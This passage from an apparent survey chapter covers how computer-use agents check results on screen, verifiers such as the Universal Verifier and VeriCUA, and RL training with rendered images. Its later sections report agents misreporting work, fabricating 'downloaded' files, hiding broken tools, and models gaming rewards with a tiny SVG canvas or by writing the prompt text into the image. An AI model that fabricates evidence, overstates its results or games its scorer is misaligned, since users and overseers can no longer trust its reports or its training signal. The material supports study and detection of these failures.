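In the notation used earlier, a program in state s produces the image R(s). At step t the agent receives R(s(t)) and chooses an action, and the program moves to a new state, s(t+1). The agent has to work out that new state from R(s(t+1)), and the harness has to capture the image at the right moment. Suppose a user asks for dark mode on a Mac. The loop can break in several places:

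- The window is still loading. The harness takes the screenshot before the settings appear, so the agent thinks its click failed and clicks again. The second click lands on whatever has appeared there in the meantime.
- The click misses. The pointer lands just outside the button, s(t+1) is the same as s(t), and the two screenshots match. An agent that can't work out why may simply try again. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a model without their training was looking for the product code of a laminate benchtop and got stuck repeating an action.
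- The agent imagines the change. The screen is still light, but the agent continues as if its click had worked. The agent in MIRAGE-Bench that sent a password to the wrong coworker made this mistake.
- The agent stops too early. It opens the page with the dark mode setting and reports that dark mode is on.

### Ten runs of the same task

An agent can complete this loop on one run and fail on the next. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran Agent S3, a screen-operating agent that used GPT-5, ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but in all ten runs on only about 36%. On the other roughly 42%, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

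Their reliability score is the chance that several runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, and we pick k of those runs at random, the chance that all k succeeded is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. The score averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has a score of 80% for one run, 47% for three and zero for ten.

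Randomness in the model's output explains only part of the variation. When the researchers removed it, the number of tasks solved in all three runs rose for two small models and fell for a third. Cosmetic changes to the desktop, unrelated to the tasks, lowered the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. Clearer instructions raised GPT-5's share from 45.4% to 57.6%, but the researchers could see the benchmark's checking scripts when they wrote those instructions.

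They also had a model study earlier runs and write a plan for later ones. This helped GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, but Claude's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2%. The researchers suspect this is because Claude tends to work through code, making changes that the model studying the runs could not easily detect. If so, the screen again left out much of what the agent had done.

### Judging the last screenshot

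Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Are We Done Yet?*, tested whether a verifier can tell from the final screen that a task is complete. They wrote 1,260 tasks, 30 for each of 42 applications that come with macOS. The tasks ranged from opening the calendar to filtering the App Store for free apps and opening the first result. Three agents attempted them: Claude Computer Use, OpenAI's Operator and the open model UI-TARS. The verifier, a vision-language model, received the task and the final screenshot, answered "done" or "not done", and gave a short reason. If it answered "not done", the agent received the reason and continued from where it stopped.

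The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels. The best of the 15 pairings of verifier and agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging UI-TARS, was right 73% of the time. The worst was right 52% of the time, and the average was about 65%. These figures don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

After one retry, the agents' success rate rose by an average of 27% in relative terms, so an agent that had completed 40% of its tasks would complete about 51%. The gain did not depend only on the verifier's accuracy. GPT-4o was right slightly less often than the small open model Qwen2-VL-7B (65% against 68%, averaged over the three agents), yet Sumyk and Kosovan list GPT-4o among the verifiers whose feedback helped most. It may have given more useful reasons, or it may have rejected more work and so given the agents more second attempts.

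Sumyk and Kosovan report no version in which the agent tried again without a reason, so the 27% includes whatever a second attempt would have achieved anyway. That could be a large part of the 27%, given how much results vary between runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran such a comparison on OSWorld, with up to five retries. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| Agent | No retries | Retries without an explanation | Retries with an explanation |
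|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Agent S3) | 57.6% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Retries alone raised success by 4% to 23% in relative terms, and adding explanations at least roughly doubled that gain. The explanations were based on the benchmark's own checks, which a user's agent would not have, so they were probably more accurate than anything a model could write from one screenshot.

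### A check after every action

If the harness checks only at the end, the agent may take ten more steps that depend on a click that missed. The harness could instead check each action. Before acting, the agent would write down the change it expects, such as "the Dark option is selected". After the action, the harness would wait until the screen stopped changing and take a new screenshot, and a verifier would look for the expected change before the agent went on.

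A rough calculation shows how much checking for failed actions might help. Suppose a task takes 13 actions, each action has a 2% chance of failing unnoticed, and any such failure ruins the task. The agent then completes about 77% of its tasks. If a check catches four out of five of these failures and the agent repairs them, it completes about 95%.

False alarms can cancel most of that gain. If the agent clicks a checkbox correctly but the verifier misses the tick, clicking again removes it. If the verifier raises a false alarm after 1% of correct actions and each false alarm ruins the task, the agent completes 83% of tasks, and the benefit falls from 18 points to 6. Correct actions that leave the screen unchanged, such as a silent save, would cause more false alarms.

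These numbers are invented, and the measured evidence is more limited. Sumyk and Kosovan judge a task only at its end and leave step-by-step judging to future work. Andrade and colleagues used self-grounded verification to check progress every five steps on OSWorld, which raised completion from 22% to 27%. Neither study measures the effect of checking after every action.

### A gain of 2.8% reported as 6.2%

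Even a perfect screenshot at every step would not guarantee a true report. One agent had to look up an image-captioning model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and report how well it performed. The agent opened the abstract of the paper that introduced the model. The abstract gives an improvement of 2.8% in CIDEr, a caption-quality score, but the agent reported 6.2%.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and the verifier that caught it. The agent had received a screenshot with the right number in it but reported a different one. It is impossible to tell from the answer whether the agent misread the number or made one up.

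Such errors were common among agents that worked from screenshots. The researchers used their verifier to count hallucinations by two agents on three web benchmarks, with 276 to 599 runs for each agent on each benchmark. One agent used GPT-5, and the other was Fara-7B, a small model from Microsoft.

| Benchmark | Hallucinations per run, Fara-7B | Hallucinations per run, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.82 | 0.42 |
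| Online-Mind2Web | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| WebTailBench | 1.08 | 0.50 |

A model estimated the counts, which include misread pages as well as invented facts. GPT-5 still hallucinated about once every two runs, so giving an agent images does not come close to eliminating false claims. The stronger model made about half as many, which suggests the choice of model also matters a good deal.

The Universal Verifier, as Rosset and colleagues call it, checks a run in these steps:

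1. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it receives anything about the run. Self-grounded verification starts in a similar way.
2. It scores the run against the criteria using only the text of the agent's actions and answer.
3. It rates how relevant every screenshot is to every criterion.
4. It selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and writes down what they show.
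5. It scores the run again with this evidence. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot wins.
6. It looks for things the user did not ask for. For example, one agent had to compare delivery times for a car part and put the part in the shopping cart.
7. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

If a criterion passes in step 2 based on the agent's account but fails in step 5 based on the screenshots, the agent probably hallucinated meeting it. Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion also keeps the evidence manageable. In a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the verifier examined only ten screenshots closely, although the whole process took 65 model calls.

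The verifier also needs a rule for claims that no screenshot confirms. It rejects a claim with no basis, such as a price that appears on no page. It rejects an answer if the agent skipped a page it needed, as when an agent named the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions. But it accepts a report that a business has no online booking if the agent looked through the site and found no booking page.

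Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with two older ones on two sets of human-labeled runs. WebVoyager's verifier receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and ignores the final answer.

| Verifier | Model | False acceptance, 140 runs | False rejection, 140 runs | False acceptance, 106 runs | False rejection, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
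| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With the same model, the Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failures than the older designs, but it still rejected nearly a third of the successes. Its 1% false acceptance rate is also optimistic, because the researchers had refined the verifier by testing it repeatedly on those 140 runs. The 8% rate from the other set is a better guide to new work. Only about one run in six in that set had succeeded, so well over a third of the runs the verifier accepted were failures, despite its low false acceptance rate.

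People first judged the set of 106 runs on their own, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had passed. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. The figures in the table use these later labels, so they could be wrong if the verifier persuaded people to change correct judgments.

One reviewer's comments suggest that it often informed them. An agent had listed the services at several UPS parcel points, and the reviewer passed the answer because the services sounded normal for UPS. The reviewer then checked again and found none of them in any screenshot. In another run, the agent searched for the cheapest used Porsche 911 and applied every filter correctly, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose. A person, like a lenient model, can accept a report because it is plausible.

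### Three videos instead of one

The Universal Verifier treats screenshots as the final authority, which works only if the screen shows the relevant evidence. VeriCUA, built by Sun and colleagues, can also read files, databases and settings after the agent has finished. It first explores the application to locate the relevant data, then lists the requirements and chooses what to inspect for each one.

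In one test, a user asked an agent to record one video on an Android phone. The agent recorded three and reported success. A judge that received the final screenshot accepted the run, and so did a checking script that a model had written for the task. A camera app can look much the same after three recordings as after one, but VeriCUA found three new videos in the phone's media store and rejected the run.

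Another task involved a playback queue. The judge rejected the run based on the final screenshot, and the generated script rejected it too. VeriCUA accepted it because the app's database contained the queue in the requested order. In a third case, on a shopping site, the last screen displayed cheap shoes. The page's accessibility tree showed that the agent had run a keyword search instead of opening the right category, and that some prices were above the user's limit.

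Images settled other cases. Every other judge passed a long desktop run because the agent had exported the finished file, but VeriCUA examined a preview and found the text at the top instead of in the centre. In a phone task, the agent recommended a park, but a screenshot of a map from 18 steps before the end showed a closer one.

In VeriCUA, a stored file or a screenshot taken after an action can count as evidence that a requirement was met, but the agent's closing message can't, nor can a screenshot taken before the action, since it shows only what the agent was about to do. When VeriCUA can inspect the device directly, it needs two separate checks to mark a requirement as unmet, and it abstains when the evidence is inconclusive.

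The next table gives the share of failed runs that each method accepted on Android phones, ordinary desktops and scientific software. All three methods used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Environment | Judge with final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs on which VeriCUA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 30% |

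Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a rejection, which lowers the false acceptance rate but misses some successes. On OSWorld, VeriCUA recognised 71.3% of the successful runs, compared with 78.1% for the generated scripts. Its measured false acceptance rate on OSWorld is probably too high, because the researchers found that the benchmark's own checker had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 runs counted as false acceptances.

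Across the three environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the runs in which an agent falsely reported that it was finished. The rest would still have reached the user as completed work.

In a second test, on AndroidWorld, VeriCUA accepted 3 of 41 failed runs both when it had access to the screen alone and when it could also read stored data. Adding the data raised the share of successes it recognised from 57.6% to 87.9%. The data therefore mostly helped it confirm work that the screen had left in doubt, as file checks did in StructAgent, rather than catch more failures. On a set of difficult Android runs, adding a pass that inspected images raised agreement with the benchmark to 87%, while repeating the code checks improved it only a little.

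Gathering the extra evidence takes time. A check took about 97 seconds on Android, so a system like this is better run at the end of a task than after each click.

### How often agents misreport their work

The best recent figures on false reports concern coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues studied logs of developers working with such agents on public software projects. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or unsupported by the record of the work. This category is broader than hallucination because it includes conclusions that are too strong but drawn from a real test.

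The study began with 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. For example, one agent tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. Only 13 claims (3.8%) misstated which actions the agent had taken or when.

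The 69.3% figure describes what kind of false claims people caught, not how often agents make them. To estimate how often, Yang and colleagues separately sampled 435 work reports and checked them against the records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.2%), and three or more in 57. The true share could be higher, because some claims could not be verified or ruled out from the records. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so they may not be typical.

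In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 4,367 that described an agent failing to carry out a task as the user expected. These posts described 6,623 failures, and in 679 of them (10.3%) the agent had misreported its own actions. One user asked for changes to 15 files and later discovered that the agent had reported them all done but left one unchanged. In another 301 failures (4.5%), the agent stopped before the task was complete.

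| Figure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| 69.3% | 235 claims that overstated success | 339 unfaithful claims that users challenged and agents admitted |
| 37.2% | 162 reports with an unfaithful claim | 435 sampled work reports |
| 10.3% | 679 cases of misreported actions | 6,623 failures described on Reddit |

The Reddit figure does not measure how often agents misreport their actions. People post about failures they notice and find annoying, and Mittal and colleagues state that they did not use the posts to estimate prevalence. When they surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no correlation between how often a failure came up on Reddit and how common it was in the users' own experience. The users also tended to rate failures as more serious when they expected them to be hard to notice, and misreported actions were among the serious, hard-to-notice kinds.

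Looking at the result would have exposed some of the false claims in Yang and colleagues' study. One agent reported that a list had infinite scrolling, but the page had a "Load more" button. Another reported that all its changes were in place, although some boxes it was supposed to turn into dropdown menus still accepted typed text. A screenshot of the application would not have exposed other false claims. For example, one agent reported that its fix was already in a pull request, but that pull request had merged over an hour before the agent wrote the fix.

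Checking a report against the log of the work can catch many false claims without any images. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 59.7% when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. These figures cover only claims that the log could settle, so they are weak evidence about claims that depend on how something looks.

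None of these studies directly tested whether visual evidence makes agents report more truthfully. Such a test would give the same agent the same tasks with and without images of its results, then count false claims both across all runs and among failed runs. Sun and colleagues measured how well a verifier catches false reports after an agent has made them, and Rosset and colleagues counted hallucinations only in agents that already had screenshots. The blocking verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* reduced false reports of success, but those agents worked with text. A separate reviewer that looks at the result might have a similar effect on visual work, but the experiments on separate review did not count false claims.

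### Files that nobody downloaded

Sometimes an agent not only misreports its work but also creates false evidence for it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. In some, the agent had to find a document online, save it under a given name and use it for a second task. The agent could search the web but had no tool for downloading files, and in one group of tasks the document did not exist.

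Most of the 11 models usually didn't report that the download had failed. Some answered questions about a document they had never read, and several wrote a file of their own, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. The researchers did not count a file as fabricated if the agent told the user that it was a simulation, or if the file itself gave any hint of this.

The same pattern appeared with simpler tasks. When the agents had to answer a question from an attached file and the tool for opening it was broken, Kimi-K2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 did best on this task but still failed to report it in 27.5%. In another group of tasks, the requested file was unreadable but the folder contained a readable one with a similar name. GLM-4.5 answered from that file without telling the user in 90% of cases. All these models date from 2025 or earlier,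 and GPT-5 judged their answers.

Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but their definition does not require any intention to deceive. Let Φ be 1 if a task appears successful and 0 if it does not, g the user's goal, R_f the agent's final report and τ the full record of the run. Deception then means that

Φ(R_f, g) > Φ(τ, g)

The agent reports success even though the record shows that it failed. The researchers found that these false reports were more frequent when the instructions required a strict answer format or combined several tasks. Instructions meant to discourage false reports reduced them only to a limited extent.

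An invented file is harder to catch than a false "Saved" message because the file exists. A verifier can see it in a screenshot of the folder and find it on the disk under the right name, and when opened, it may look like a plausible document. To detect the invention, the verifier has to check where the file came from, by looking for a successful download in the harness's record or by comparing the file with the original online.

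## Training models on how their output looks

The loops described so far leave the model unchanged. A model that places a Save button over a text box will probably do it again, and the harness will have to run another round of rendering and criticism. Training can build some of that criticism into the model, which may then write better code at the first attempt or make better repairs after feedback. It matters which of these a study measured, because better first attempts reduce the need for visual feedback, while better repairs make it more useful. The studies below all scored the finished work, and none counted false claims.

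### Copying the best pages from a loop

The simplest approach is to run a loop, keep its best results and train the model to produce them directly. For each of 1,200 requests for web pages, Sansford and colleagues kept the highest-scoring version of the page. They then trained Distill-Qwen-14B to write that page from the request alone, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The training data did not include the critiques.

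Its average score rose 4.4%, from 5.24 to 5.47, with almost no increase in tokens. That is about half the 8.7% gain after three cycles of the loop, and about a quarter of the inflated 17.8% gain from choosing each page's best version.

Training kept some of the loop's improvements better than others. It raised the appearance score by 5.7%, compared with 10.4% for three cycles of the loop, and improved code quality, which the loop had slightly lowered. But the score for how well the visible page met the request rose by only 2.9%, compared with 16.8% for the loop. A model can probably learn general habits such as tidy spacing from examples, whereas a search box missing from a particular page is easier to catch by looking at that page.

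Some of the gain may have little to do with rendering. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, criticised the training pages, so Distill-Qwen-14B may have partly learned Sonnet's preferences.

### Scoring a group of attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes code, a renderer turns the code into an image, and a scorer gives the image a number called the reward. The scorer can compare the image with a target, or it can be a multimodal model that judges the image against the request. Training then makes the model more likely to write high-scoring code. Because this method needs only the reward, the model doesn't need a good page to copy, and training works even though nobody can calculate how each character of the code affected the pixels.

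Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same request. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is its reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a model makes four attempts to remove the shark's teeth:

| Result | Reward | Advantage |
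|---|---|---|
| The code does not render | 0 | −1.54 |
| The teeth are still there | 0.5 | 0 |
| The teeth and the fins are gone | 0.6 | +0.31 |
| Only the teeth are gone | 0.9 | +1.23 |

Training makes the first program less likely and the last two more likely, with a limit on how far one update can go. The finless shark is wrong, but it becomes slightly more likely because its reward was above the group's average. If all four attempts had earned 0.9, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them. Adding the same amount to every reward also changes nothing, since only the differences within the group matter.

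### Learning from pictures without reference code

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Only with Images*, used this method to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write code that reproduces a chart or web page from a picture. Their system, RRVF, gives the model up to four turns. After each draft, a tool renders the code, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B describes how the result differs from the original. At the end, the larger model also scores how similar the two images are. The reward is

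R = 0.2 × similarity + 0.8 × format + 1.0 × tool use

The format term penalises badly structured answers and code that does not run. The tool term gives one third of a point for each successful call, up to one point, or the full point if similarity exceeds 0.95.

These weights seem odd for a method based on images, because one extra tool call adds 0.33 to the reward, while raising the similarity from 0 to 0.95 adds only 0.19. Early in training, the reward therefore mostly teaches the model to write code that runs and to use the tool. Once every attempt in a group gets the full score for format and tool use, those terms cancel out and similarity alone determines the advantages.

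Chen and colleagues argue that checking an image is much easier than writing the code for it. Someone who can't program a chart can still notice that a bar is missing. The score also doesn't depend on which program produced the image, so the method needs no reference code. A result on the chart benchmark ChartMimic supports the argument well. The trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.4, while the 72-billion-parameter model that had judged it scored 47.3, so a model can evidently be used to train another that outperforms it on the same task.

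In the tests, the trained model answered in a single pass, without tools or feedback, so the results measure first drafts and don't show whether the model became better at revising. The table compares this model with the original and with one trained on reference code from ChartMimic. The second benchmark, Plot2Code, was not used to train either trained model.

| Model | ChartMimic, code that ran | ChartMimic, overall score | Plot2Code, code that ran | Plot2Code, GPT-4o's rating | The same, only charts that ran |
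|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 38.2 | 70.5% | 3.40 | 4.82 |
| Trained on reference code | 69.0% | 60.2 | 49.2% | 2.47 | 5.02 |
| RRVF | 97.8% | 64.4 | 96.2% | 4.44 | 4.61 |

RRVF most clearly improved how often the model's code runs. On Plot2Code, this explains the whole improvement in GPT-4o's rating, because the charts that ran scored slightly lower than the original model's. That comparison is a little unfair to RRVF, because the original model's code failed more often and may have failed on the hardest charts, which would then be left out of its average. Still, there is no sign in these figures that the charts looked better.

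The web results are more encouraging. After training on 2,000 screenshots, the model raised GPT-4o's score from 84.2 to 91.5 on 500 other pages from the same collection. Browsers display most web code even if it contains mistakes, so this gain probably reflects appearance more than the chart results do. For charts, *CharTide* (2026) tracked the visual reward only among programs that ran. That reward rose throughout training, so this kind of training can improve how charts look as well as how many programs run.

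### Rejecting revisions that make the page worse

In *ReLook*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write web pages from written requests. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the request, the code and three screenshots of each page, taken when it has loaded and one and two seconds later, and returns a score and suggestions. The reward is zero if any screenshot is invalid. During training, the share of pages that rendered properly rose from about 40% to about 80%.

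Revisions often made a page worse even when the suggestions were good. At first, training penalized such revisions, but the model learned to avoid the penalty by revising less often. The researchers then changed training to accept a revision only if it beats the best score so far. If it doesn't, the model tries again, up to ten times, before that run stops revising.

The next table shows average scores on 300 tasks from ArtifactsBench, a benchmark of interactive pages and graphics. Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was not the judge used in training, scored the results from 0 to 100.

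| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.59 | 21.04 |
| Trained on image scores, no revision | 24.89 | 21.67 |
| ReLook without the critic | 25.44 | 22.32 |
| ReLook with the critic | 27.88 | 23.08 |

Without the critic, the model revises its code up to three times but receives no screenshots or comments. Both models kept just over 60% of their gain this way, and the average time per request fell from 123 seconds to 18. For Qwen, most of the gain it kept came from training on image scores, which did not require practice in revising code.

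The critic added another 2.44 points for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama. Li and colleagues also found that the original model's pages deteriorated after two or three rounds of feedback, while the trained model's kept improving. This suggests that training helped the model use criticism. In a blind comparison on 100 tasks, people preferred the trained Qwen's page in 50 and the original's in 20, with no difference in the other 30.

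Training on image scores doesn't reliably improve how well a page works. On a set of web tasks with functional tests, training on image scores alone lowered Qwen's pass rate from 65.0% to 63.3% but raised Llama's from 57.5% to 61.8%. With the full ReLook training, Qwen reached 67.5% and Llama 63.8%.

Removing the critic could also lead to hallucination. To prepare the model for working alone, training can include a small reward for imitating the critic's comments. The critic wrote those comments from screenshots, but the model has only its code. If the model says that a button overlaps the text box, it may have soundly inferred this from the code, or it may have made it up. The study measured the quality of the pages but not whether such remarks were true.

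### Better drafts or better revisions

VFLM, the text-layout model, learned to revise in two stages. Guo and colleagues first had a weaker model produce flawed layouts. They then gave a stronger model each flawed layout with the correct version, and it wrote the reflections and changes that led from one to the other. They trained VFLM on these examples but left the flawed first attempts out of the training so that it would learn the corrections and not the mistakes.

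The second stage used GRPO, with rewards for the final layout's appearance and the accuracy of its text. A separate model, trained on pairs of layouts at four levels of quality, scored appearance. The researchers had deliberately damaged some of these layouts by moving or deleting text.

The researchers also tried a more elaborate reward, which gave separate credit for a good first draft, for each improvement and for stopping at the right time. It worked about as well as the simple reward for the first 250 training steps and then fell behind, finishing with a text score of 0.924 compared with 0.938.

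In *VisRefiner*, Deng, Yao and Zhang (2026) focused on the link between a visible difference and the edit that removes it. They introduced faults into working web pages, such as a wrong colour, a shifted block or a missing button. The model, again Qwen2.5-VL-7B, received the faulty code, its rendered image and the target image, and learned to write the corrected code. The first stage of training used about 20,000 such examples, including some of an earlier model's mistakes.

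A short round of GRPO on 400 pages followed. Part of its reward measured how much of the remaining gap a revision closed:

(s_new − s_old) / (1 − s_old)

where s is the similarity to the target. A revision that raises similarity from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half of the gap and earns 0.5. A revision that doesn't improve the page earns nothing from this part.

The table shows each model's first-draft results separately from its gains from revising. For VFLM, "before" means after the first stage of training but before GRPO, and the text score is multiplied by 100. For VisRefiner, "before" means the original Qwen model, and the model revises once.

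| Model and test | First draft, before | First draft, after | Gain from revising, before | Gain from revising, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFLM, text accuracy | 79.1 | 90.7 | +0.7 | +3.1 |
| VisRefiner, its own test pages | 87.5 | 92.0 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| VisRefiner, Design2Code | 85.4 | 88.6 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| VisRefiner, harder Design2Code pages | 76.7 | 85.6 | +1.1 | +0.7 |

In every row, training improved the first draft more than it improved the revising, even though VFLM's main reward was for the final version and VisRefiner trained only on revising. About five-sixths of the rise in VFLM's final text score was already present in its first drafts. Practice at repairing code seems to teach a model what its code will look like when rendered, and the model can use that knowledge before it receives any image.

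Training also improved the models' revisions, though less clearly. With VFLM, the gain from revising rose from almost nothing to a useful amount. With VisRefiner, small losses became small gains on two of its three tests. On the harder pages, the original model gained more from revising than the trained one, but its first drafts had more to fix. Deng and colleagues had people compare pages before and after a revision. The trained model visibly changed more pages than the original Qwen did, and it made slightly more pages worse.

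A fairer test of revising gives each model a draft that it did not write. *UI2Code^N* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on 100 real and 100 synthetic web pages, counting how often a model's revision looked closer to the target than the supplied draft did. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate of its 9-billion-parameter model from 76% to 80% on the real pages and from 89% to 94% on the synthetic ones. With so few pages, both gains could be chance. With the same training, the model's success rate at writing pages from scratch rose from 79.3% to 88.6% on Design2Code's 484 pages, a gain that is much less likely to be chance.

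The earlier, supervised stage may have mattered more for revising. It included examples of revision, and a related model of the same size without this training succeeded on only 42% of the real pages and 46% of the synthetic ones. Examples don't always help this much. Training on EASEL's brush strokes produced only a small gain.

### When the score rises but the work does not improve

Reinforcement learning improves whatever the scorer measures, and a model that tries thousands of programs can find ways to raise the score without doing the job. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) describes two such tricks in models that learned to write SVG drawings. In one, the training software originally took the size of the rendered image from the model's code. The model learned to specify a tiny drawing area, which removed most of the detail and made the comparison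 score artificially high.

The other trick appeared when the model drew from written requests. CLIP scored how well the picture matched the request, and the model wrote the request in the picture as text. For example, a model could earn a good score by typing "a shark with no teeth" on a blank page instead of drawing a shark. *RULER* (2026) tries to prevent this with a separate scoring guide for each request, which requires the picture itself to convey the idea and marks down text used as a shortcut. Models also tend to add elements that lengthen the code without improving the image, according to *RefineSVG* (2026), whose reward therefore includes a term for efficiency.

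In other cases the scorer can't detect the fault. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) describes a chart with overlapping text that earned full marks from a program that compared its text, colours and other elements with the original's. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a chart with misplaced bubbles and errors in its vertical axis and colour scale that scored above 0.99 on DINO, an image model often used to measure similarity. DINO is trained to ignore small shifts in position, but in a chart a small shift can change the data shown.

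Liu and colleagues trained a different scorer to list the faults in an image and rate the severity of each. Using this scorer as the reward for training Qwen3-VL-8B on charts raised the model's average score from 69.6 to 78.0. The DINO reward raised it to 76.1, so even a coarse scorer improved the model considerably. The gap was larger for a second model, which started at 67.4 and reached 77.5 with Liu and colleagues' scorer and 72.5 with DINO.

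A scorer that approves too readily does a different kind of damage, because training on its scores can teach a model to produce more faulty work. In a single loop, the same agreement bias just lets some bad work through. Suppose the scorer can only accept or reject, and it accepts two correct pages and one faulty page but rejects a second faulty page. All three accepted pages receive the same advantage, +0.58, so training reinforces the fault as strongly as the correct work. If the scorer accepts all four, the model learns nothing from the group. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case from an assembly task, in which a vision-language model repeatedly signalled success too early and the trained agent's reward kept rising although it never completed the task.

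Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the scorer first. On 100 examples, the scorer's choice of the better-looking page matched people's choice 62% of the time before training and 94% afterward. They also compared each page that rendered with the other attempts in a small tournament, and based its reward on how many it beat. A revision that scored lower than the page it started from received no reward.

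This worked better than giving each page a separate score. With CLIP similarity as the reward, the model wrote worse pages than it had before reinforcement learning. VisRefiner did improve with a CLIP-based reward, so the measure can help in some setups. Yang and colleagues also checked for one likely trick, fixing elements at exact positions so that the page matches the screenshot but breaks at other window sizes. The share of such elements fell from 0.7% to 0.5% during training.
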